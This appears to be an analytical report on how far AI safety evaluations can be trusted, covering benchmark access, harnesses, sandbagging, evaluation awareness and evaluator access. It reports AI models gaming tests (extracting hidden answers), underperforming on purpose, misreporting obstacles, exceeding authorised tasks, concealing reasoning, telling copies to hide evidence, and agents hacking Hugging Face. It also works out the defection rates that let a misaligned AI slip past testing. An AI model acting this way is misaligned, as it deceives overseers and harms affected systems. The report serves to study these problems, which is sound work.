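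Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not at first explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or access. Epoch later accepted slightly more of the blame, saying that the contract would have allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

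OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. It also had a verbal agreement with Epoch not to train on the problems. The timing partly supports OpenAI's account, since Epoch announced the benchmark only in November 2024 and OpenAI would have had little time to tailor o3 to it. Outsiders still could not verify the account, because a developer can benefit from test questions in ways that are hard to trace, such as testing several versions of a model on them and releasing the one that does best.

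This is weaker evidence of gaming than the Maverick case, where the submitted and released versions performed differently. These accounts don't show that access raised o3's score. They do show that OpenAI had a contractual right to decide when the public learned of its involvement, and readers needed to know about that involvement to judge the result. Sponsors often ask for such control, so this alone is little evidence of OpenAI's motives. Epoch has promised to disclose funding and data access from the outset in future, including for the harder problems OpenAI has since commissioned.

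### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness gives the model information about the task, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier steps the model can still access. Changing the harness can have a larger effect than anything described so far, even when everyone involved is open about it.

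ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses and reports both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps, and condenses the record of a long game instead of losing it.

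| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the harness makes a large difference at every level. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

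OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's harness five weeks before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI enabled two settings to correct these problems, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so it argues that testing with them gives a better picture of what its customers get.

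OpenAI benefits from this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. ARC Prize also has a reasonable case for the Standard harness, because models from different companies are easier to compare if they all use the same simple set-up. It now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them.

Other people caused confusion by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how this comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was much better than Sol, but part of the apparent jump came from changing the harness.

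The choice of harness matters even more on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 were such a test, and a government restricted any model scoring above 80%. At every effort level, Astra would be restricted if tested with the Provider Adapter but not if tested with the Standard harness. A developer that wanted a low score could avoid mentioning the two settings that its own products use, and an evaluator in a hurry might overlook them anyway.

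### Arranging a low score

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the 2024 experiment that brought the term sandbagging into AI research. Researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then missed questions that it answered correctly under ordinary instructions.

This shows that a developer could lower a danger score with very little effort. The result is not surprising, since the model was only following instructions, and it does not show whether companies do this. An evaluator could detect such an instruction by reading the model's standing instructions, which Charnock and colleagues include in even their lowest level of access. Detection is harder if the developer trains the model to underperform, or if the model holds back without its developer's knowledge.

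*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later studied trained sandbagging through a contest in which one team built models that underperformed under certain conditions and another team tried to identify them. A model counted as sandbagging only if its builders could reliably make it score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which showed that it still had the ability. The builders could also submit harmless models designed to look suspicious, so the second team could not succeed by accusing every model with a low score.

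The harmless models matter because a false accusation could harm an honest developer, and the cause of a low score can't be determined from the score alone. The contest was still simpler than a real case because its models followed a rule the researchers had trained into them and did not have to work out for themselves when underperforming would be useful. The researchers allowed this because future models might underperform on purpose without writing down any reasoning about it, but thought the assumption was probably too cautious for the models of the time.

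An auditor would need evidence from inside the company, such as training records or messages about the test, to establish that a developer meant to mislead. An evaluator without that access can compare how the developer prepares the same model for different tests. If the developer uses its best harness for product benchmarks and a generic one for danger tests, cost is a poor explanation, because Astra's better set-up was also cheaper. The developer may have overlooked the difference, in which case it should be willing to let the evaluator repeat the danger test with the better harness.

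## When the model behaves differently from what its developer intends

A developer can prepare a model honestly, show evaluators everything it has, and still be wrong about how the model will behave. Developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly, through training that rewards outputs that score well, so the model may come to behave better in tests than elsewhere without the developer noticing.

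In this section, a model is straightforward if it behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, and strategic if it behaves differently during tests in ways that help it pass. A model can be strategic in this sense without having wishes or making plans.

### Four combinations of developer and model

| Developer | Model | What a good test result means | What an organisational audit would reveal |
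|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Straightforward | The model did well, within the limits of the test | Ordinary mistakes, such as a test too short to find rare failures |
| Strategic | Straightforward | The model may have done well because of the version, timing or set-up that the developer chose | Probably the problem itself, if the auditor can see unpublished results and records of decisions |
| Candid | Strategic | The model may have done well because it responded to signs of a test, which misled the developer too | No dishonesty, because there was none; perhaps indirect evidence about the model in incident and training records |
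| Strategic | Strategic | Very little | Perhaps the developer's part in the problem, but not necessarily the model's |

An audit is most useful when the developer is strategic and the model is straightforward. The people who chose a weak set-up or withheld a result know what they did and have usually left records. When a strategic model has misled an honest developer, nobody at the company knows. The safety team believes its results, the documents are consistent with what the staff say, and the stored scores match the published ones. An auditor who checked only the developer's honesty could gain unwarranted confidence in the model.

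When the developer and its model both behave strategically, the auditor may discover what the developer did and assume it is the only reason the results were misleading. For example, the auditor might find that the developer left out an unfavourable test, insist on its publication, and then trust the favourable results, even though the model may have behaved differently in those tests than it would in use. This can happen without the developer knowing about the model's behaviour, as long as the developer has a reason not to investigate results it likes.

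### A game between an evaluator and an AI

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* analyses this problem as a game. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI, which either complies or defects (misbehaves). The evaluator then decides whether to deploy a second copy, which faces the same choice in real use. If the evaluator doesn't deploy it, both sides get 0. After deployment, a misaligned AI (one with aims its developer did not intend) gets 1 for defecting. The evaluator gets 1 if the deployed copy complies and −1 if it defects.

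For the simplest version, assume that the evaluator deploys the AI only if it passes the test, and that complying in deployment is worth 0 to a misaligned AI, the same as not being in use at all. An AI that can't tell the test from deployment has to defect with the same probability, p, in both. It succeeds only if it complies in the test and then defects in deployment. The probability of this is:

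p × (1 − p)

The AI's chance of success is highest when p is 0.5, where it reaches 25%. An AI that can tell the test from what follows it complies in the test, defects afterwards and succeeds every time.

An AI that can't tell tests from real use must comply in all N tests before it defects. If it defects with probability p each time, its chance of success is p(1 − p)^N, which is highest when p is 1/(N + 1). For nine tests, the best p is 0.1, and the chance of success falls to 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 4%. Extra tests don't lower the chance of success for an AI that recognises all of them.

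The paper applies the same reasoning to a coding assistant that goes through 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real uses. A misaligned assistant that can't tell tests from real use does best by inserting a security flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it inserts about 10 flaws in real use. Testing catches most such assistants and limits the damage the rest can do.

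A developer that ignored this kind of adjustment could become much too confident that its assistant is aligned. Suppose the developer initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would defect in a fixed 1% of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, it would put the chance of misalignment at less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant defects at the rate that suits it best, the same tests would leave the chance at about 27% (0.37/1.37). If a misaligned assistant recognises every test, the chance remains 50%.

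The results also depend on the payoffs. Let u be what complying in deployment is worth to the AI. Its best rate of defection is 1 − N/((N + 1)(1 − u)), or zero if that number is negative. With nine tests, an AI for which u is at least 0.1 never defects, because it risks losing too much by failing a test. If u is −1, so that the AI would do better out of use than complying in deployment, it defects 55% of the time and almost never passes all nine tests.

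This result is encouraging only if evaluators can recognise every kind of harm. The paper adds a third action, "pretend", for misbehaviour that the evaluator can't distinguish from compliance, such as a flaw that looks like an honest mistake. A misaligned AI gains more from pretending than from complying, so it never complies. By the formula above, if pretending is worth at least a tenth as much as open defection, an AI facing nine tests never defects openly, so it passes all nine while still doing some harm.

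### When only some situations are recognisable

Real models may recognise some tests and miss others, so the paper considers an AI that usually sees nothing informative but occasionally sees a sure sign of where it is. The results depend heavily on whether these signs appear in testing or in deployment.

Suppose an AI faces nine tests and can never be sure that it is being tested, but can recognise deployment with certainty 20% of the time. Its best strategy is to comply unless it is certain that it is deployed. It then passes every test and misbehaves in deployment 20% of the time, five times as often as an AI that can never tell the two apart. Running 1,000 tests instead of nine would not lower the 20%.

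Now suppose the AI recognises 90% of tests but never sees a sure sign that it is in real use. When it sees no sign of a test, it is probably in real use, so it does best by defecting whenever it is unsure. It then passes all nine tests 39% of the time (0.9^9). More tests do help here, and with 99 its best chance of success falls to about 4%.

Making tests more realistic therefore solves only part of the problem. Evaluators also need to ask whether real use contains anything that never appears in a test. A developer could help by limiting the released model to situations like those in the tests, although this would make the product less useful.

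The game leaves out a lot, including the cost of testing and any monitoring by the company after release. The paper warns against concluding from this simple version that enough tests could make the harm arbitrarily small. That conclusion fails if some misbehaviour is undetectable or if the AI can sometimes recognise deployment with certainty.

### How often models recognise a test

Apollo Research published an early example in 2025, which the same paper reproduces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to answer biology questions after reading documentation stating that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers, then suggested that this might really be a test of ethics. It then gave the correct answers. The answers alone would have looked honest, but the reasoning showed that a suspicion about the test had influenced them.

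In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI measured how evaluation awareness changes with training. It rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A single run can't establish how quickly other models will change, but it suggests that a developer could increase evaluation awareness without intending to.

By early 2026, models' awareness of being tested was already limiting what evaluators could learn. Apollo received one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. According to a passage from Anthropic's safety report that Ivanov quotes in an online discussion, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it had gained much evidence. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the model and agreed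 that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR also had the impression that similar behaviours might remain undetected, and recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

A low count of the times a model mentions a test can be falsely reassuring, because the model could recognise and respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both the propensity of four models to distinguish evaluation from deployment and their ability to do so. The test scenarios made the model a research assistant inside an AI company, where it had opportunities to sabotage safety research.

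Models' written reasoning may also be becoming less reliable as evidence. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to intentionally conceal or disguise its reasoning, although it could not yet do this consistently on harder problems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz) quotes OpenAI's finding that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. If both trends continue, a future fall in recorded evaluation awareness could mean that models recognise fewer tests or only that they reveal less.

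In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, 100 contributing experts similarly warned that testing before release was becoming harder across the field because models were increasingly aware that people were studying them, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also undermine a test by cheating, even if it hides nothing. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic set-up. In one task, the model obtained information about the hidden tests that would grade its work, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

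Besides counting the cheating as failure or as success, METR tried discarding those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

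Each way of handling cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding an answer key. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why that confidence interval is so wide.

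METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but the cheating had made METR's own measurement unreliable, so METR had to give more weight to OpenAI's scores. When a model behaves strategically, outside evaluators depend more on the developer's candour.

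METR also warned that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats. Therefore, the cheating rate in these tests is a poor guide to how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break a customer's rules.

### How training for clean results can hide a problem

METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. Because OpenAI had detected and reported this fairly overt misbehaviour, METR thought OpenAI would probably have noticed more serious tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved far less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

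A developer ought to want its models to misbehave less, but training can make bad behaviour less visible without making it less likely. Suppose 20% of the models that a developer might produce have a hidden tendency to deceive users. A test detects the tendency in 90% of the models that have it, and models without the tendency always pass. Then 82% of models pass, and a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being deceptive.

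The developer now trains against whatever the test detects. If this leaves the tendency in place but makes the test expose it only one time in ten, 98% of models pass. The developer's results look much better although no model has become safer, and the test is much less useful because a model that passes now has an 18% chance of being deceptive.

There is some evidence that a model can behave differently from what its developer intends. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* cites an experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalised a reasoning model for showing deceptive reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide signs of that reasoning but kept the undesirable behaviour. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company refrained from training against the chain of thought, because refraining reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

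A less obvious way for a developer to weaken a test is to run it too often. The blogger nostalgebraist objects to a process in which a developer runs the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training, uses the results to guide the training, and apparently continues until it gets enough passes. The released model will then have passed more or less by design. If each faulty snapshot has a 20% chance of passing, independently of the others, a developer that tests ten of them has an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.8^10).

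Developers can do all of this in good faith. An engineer who sees a model lying to users will naturally want to train it not to, and customers will be grateful if that works. The temptation is stronger when more depends on the test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model's internal use. That makes the evaluation more useful than one nobody acts on, but it also gives the people training the model a stronger reason to keep training until it passes.

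Redwood Research argues that a clean assessment before release is good evidence only if the model cannot evade the tests and training has not accidentally made misbehaviour harder to detect. Evaluators can check the first condition by testing whether the actual model can fool them, but nobody can check the second without knowing how the developer trained the model.

An organisational audit can help here even if the developer is candid. METR recommends analysing a developer's internal incidents and considering whether its training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. To do this, an evaluator would need to know which behaviours the developer trained against and how it detected them. If the developer used the same monitoring system to train the model and to count incidents, a fall in incidents is weak evidence that the model behaves better. The evidence is stronger if records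 that played no part in training, such as complaints from staff who use the model every day, show the same fall.

METR doubts that anyone can check this in a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. In its June 2026 progress report, METR considers periodic assessments of the whole company much more promising for judging the risk of misalignment than evaluations of a single release. Months of internal use also produce many more records of a model's behaviour than a week of outside evaluation.

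These methods still depend partly on the developer's word. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions important to the report's argument, but it could not publish the answers at the time. The records may also become less trustworthy. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI activity as security-critical, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

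But such reviews can lead a developer to change its training. Anthropic says that drafting the pilot report and working with its reviewers supported changes meant to make its models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. If those changes work, the next clean result would be stronger evidence than the previous one.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it would not, because the model had done badly in internal safety tests. Rai (2026) summarises the findings, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking first.

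Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor in other ways. It could complete more complex tasks and was less likely to stop before it had finished. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the difficulty of training an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. OpenAI was still investigating the cause of the regression, but a developer could get unintended behaviour simply by rewarding persistence, which customers want, if the model then also persists when it ought to stop and ask.

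The decision is evidence of OpenAI's candour, because the company had found the problem itself and the cancellation was costly. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI was also trying to win business customers back from Anthropic. It had already paused some work over safety concerns in August. At that time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was insisting that it had no need to slow down, and both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings.

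Self-interest could explain the decision just as well, since OpenAI was already under scrutiny. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and another deceptive agent would have been very damaging to its reputation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents and that Florida's attorney general was suing the company. The public also learned little about the evidence. Jain said the model had performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal notes that the Wall Street Journal did not report which ones.

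Whatever their motive, OpenAI's managers acted when the company's tests detected a regression. This is evidence of how the company treats bad results, but not of how far its good results can be trusted. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because its misbehaviour was visible in the tests. A model with the same faults that behaved better during testing might have gone on sale in October.

OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, so the next results matter more than the cancellation. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. In the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The new model also had more evaluation awareness and was better able to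 evade monitoring.

OpenAI may have corrected most of what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the published results can't rule out that it produced a model that is better at passing the same tests. The results only partly match the pattern that METR said would worry it, since some misbehaviour is still visible. OpenAI also published these unflattering findings itself, which is more consistent with candour than with an attempt to make the model look well behaved.

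David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026, is much more critical of the company. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his view that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough. Robinson is criticizing the companies' culture, so OpenAI could still have made the right decision about one model even if he is right.

### Strategy or learned pattern

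Much of this behaviour can be explained without assuming that any model is strategic in the ordinary sense. Language models learn from text that includes discussions of AI tests, so a model that remarks on being in a test may be continuing a familiar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also fits a non-strategic explanation quite well. The model cheated in ways that would raise its score if METR failed to notice, even though a low score would have been more reassuring. This is easier to explain if the model had simply learned to get high scores than if it was scheming to look safe, since it would then have had little reason to raise its score.

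Recognising a test might even make a model behave worse. Pan cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. If a model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a puzzle or fiction, a test may exaggerate how badly it would behave in real use. Pan suggests that consistent, serious misbehaviour in response to a harness might still count as an alignment failure, depending on how feasible it is to build one without the same problem.

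*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* argues that a model's test results can mislead even if the model only behaves as if it were strategic. In the paper's example, researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to avoid ones that replicated quickly, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. Without reasoning about the checks, the organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during those episodes. Some weeds have similarly evolved to look like crops, also without reasoning, because farmers pulled out the ones that didn't.

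A developer that repeatedly discards or corrects models that misbehave in its tests may end up with one that behaves well only in those tests. So even if a model is incapable of scheming, a clean test may not be good evidence of how it will behave in real use.

The distinction still affects what an evaluator should do next. If the model has learned to respond to superficial features of a test, the evaluator can change the wording, the tools or the scenario and see whether the behaviour changes too. A new kind of test would probably work for a while, because the model hasn't learned a response to it. If the model can work out what a test is for, it may recognise the new test as well, so evidence that doesn't come from tests, such as records of ordinary use or an analysis of the model's internals, becomes more important.

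The paper warns that analysing a model's internals might not solve the problem either, because the model could learn or evolve to make that evidence less informative. It adds that this may be harder than defeating an ordinary benchmark. The paper also discusses the view that testing will stop working altogether for AI systems much more capable than people, so that better tests would only create a false sense of safety. The first author has some sympathy with that view, but the paper says the evidence for it is far from conclusive.

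An evaluator who can't tell why a model behaves differently in tests and in real use should be careful about accusing anyone, because the difference alone doesn't show that the developer arranged it or that the model planned it. But if the developer keeps citing the clean test result after an evaluator has pointed out the difference, and doesn't mention the problem, it is knowingly leaving out relevant information.

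## What AI companies allowed evaluators to do, 2023 to August 2026

Developers hold most of the evidence that could show whether a model is safe or merely does well in tests. Between 2023 and August 2026, the leading companies let outsiders see more of this evidence. But each company set or negotiated its own terms, which could change from one evaluation to the next.

### The first tests and a long gap

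METR seems to have had no special access for at least a year after its informal tests of GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, though those tests gave many people in AI safety the impression that it regularly saw new models before release. The next model in METR's list of evaluations is GPT-4o, in August 2024, about three months after its public release.

Other evaluators also had little access. In 2024, public information pointed to only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluation organisation before release, in which Google gave the UK's institute minimal access. Google also let a few outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and paid them for their time. The groups could turn off the model's safety filters but could not see inside it.

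Companies also used outside red-teamers, experts who try to provoke harmful behaviour, so they could still say that outsiders had tested their models. A red-teamer might spend ten hours on a model, whereas an evaluation organisation could bring a set of tests that had taken thousands of hours to develop.

Practical problems explain part of the gap. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic said working with METR had required a lot of scientific and engineering support. Someone on the evaluators' side later said that Anthropic had been rebuilding the system that ran its models, and that both organisations kept changing their contacts as they grew. These are believable reasons for a difficult first evaluation but weaker reasons for refusing later ones, because much of the work goes into setting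 up access the first time.

### OpenAI's o3 and the 2025 survey

METR published its report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released the models. METR warned that it had tested them for a relatively short time and only with simple agent software, and that it expected better results with more effort to draw out the models' abilities.

In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, OpenAI reported that the evaluator with the longest continuous access had more than two weeks. The next option on the form was more than three weeks, so that access probably lasted between 10 and 15 working days. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days even for basic assurance. The survey had no question about the shortest period of access.

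OpenAI let evaluators test early versions of o3 and candidates for the final release. It also reported giving access to models without safety training or filters. The form listed two deeper kinds of access, fine-tuning and direct access to a model's internals, and OpenAI selected neither. Evaluators focused most on hacking ability, which the American and British government institutes and a firm called Pattern Labs all tested. Only Apollo Research tested for scheming.

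Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish anything they found in pre-release testing, but they could test the released model and publish those results freely. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One excerpt makes anything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model OpenAI's confidential information. A version of a model counts as unreleased if the public still can't use it when the evaluator wants to publish. Results from testing a version without safety training, which OpenAI never intends to sell, therefore stay confidential even after the ordinary version launches. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.

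OpenAI says it reviews outside evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that some evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published detailed work after such a review. Checking for accuracy can prevent mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute interpretations it dislikes, and readers see only the version both sides accepted.

Two other companies also answered. xAI said it had not commissioned any independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it had, but added that it intended to share its model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. It reported more than three weeks of access, longer than OpenAI reported, with safety filters off and no limit on the number of queries. It also selected four publication arrangements, ranging from complete freedom for the evaluator to a report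 published by the company after possible redactions. Zhipu's reported terms look more generous than OpenAI's, but outsiders can't confirm them without knowing who the evaluators were.

Some developers took no part in evaluations of their models. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in the first half of 2025 and marked the reports "No company involvement". Their Chinese developers had published the weights, so METR did not need permission. Published weights give an evaluator independence and, in principle, full access to the model's internals. But the evaluator can't warn anyone before the release, and learns nothing about unreleased models or how the company uses them.

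METR's list contains 14 entries for model evaluations up to August 2026, and developers cooperated in 11 of them. Nine of those 11 covered OpenAI models and four covered Anthropic models, including two that covered both. None covered a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although all three have given METR free access and usage credits. METR may have done other work that it can't publish. OpenAI's restrictions are unusually well documented partly because the company has taken part in so many published evaluations.

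### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, relying on safeguards to stop most users from exploiting its hacking ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a general technique for getting around those safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It also said other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but UK AISI could not properly test that version.

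Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, accepts that the new safeguards may work and that OpenAI's monitoring of users adds some protection. He objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and argues that a private company should not make the final decision about releasing such a model. The article does not explain what prevented a proper second test, so the episode is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives. If the only obstacle was the launch date, a second test would probably have caused only a short delay, since the original attack took just six hours.

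Two months later, OpenAI did limit a launch at a government's request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had shown the US government the new models' capabilities and its release plans, and the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners.

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was also better in several ways than the access OpenAI had described for o3. Besides the final model and the "railfree" version, METR received the raw chain of thought and updated answers to questions it had asked about the company earlier in the year. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the report, which was more restrictive than the agreement behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published five weeks earlier.

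### How METR negotiated the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into a public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt. The finished report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

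The procedure had four steps.

1. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also answered questions about what those models could do and how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could remove or anonymise any of them.
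4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could leave without public notice, so it could apparently read METR's private findings before deciding whether to stay, much like a manager in Dye's model. xAI and Amazon are not in the report, and the public can't tell whether either left, declined or never received an invitation.

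METR may have needed to let companies leave without anyone noticing to get four competitors to agree to an untested process. A company that feared a damaging report risked much less by joining on those terms. But the terms also meant that readers could learn less from the list of companies that finished.

The terms also affected what METR published. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed some interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR did not mark where they had been. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This reduces the risk for a company with weak monitoring, because readers can't easily single it out, but it also means a company that spent more on strong monitoring gets no credit for it.

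These terms did not prevent unwelcome findings. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that its broad access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

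The report also described a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring. A METR researcher had worked inside the company for three weeks, acting as if they were a misbehaving AI, and had fooled or disabled parts of the monitoring with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This makes the finding less alarming, because an AI agent does much of its planning in a chain of thought that monitors can read. METR notes that a member of Anthropic's staff initiated the exercise, separately from the larger project.

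### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their working conditions in unusual detail.

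The original plan gave them two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and another two on 15 August. At first, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, so they could learn little from them about agents that had used the same secret message board without joining the break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, some of which were also in the first set.

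To check whether this larger set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though many transcripts lacked small parts. OpenAI also let them speak in some depth with nine of its researchers, and raised their rate limit for analysis with its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. These are good reasons to think OpenAI wanted the inquiry to get the facts right.

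OpenAI also decided which facts the inquiry would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited it to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Both periods ended before the agents compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the security breach extended, or whether the planned repairs would work.

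It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had just argued that inquiries into serious incidents should cover this question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, so it may not have had an answer to share. But OpenAI also removed details it did have about how it had trained and used the main model involved, so the public couldn't see them. The researchers couldn't query that model either. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it.

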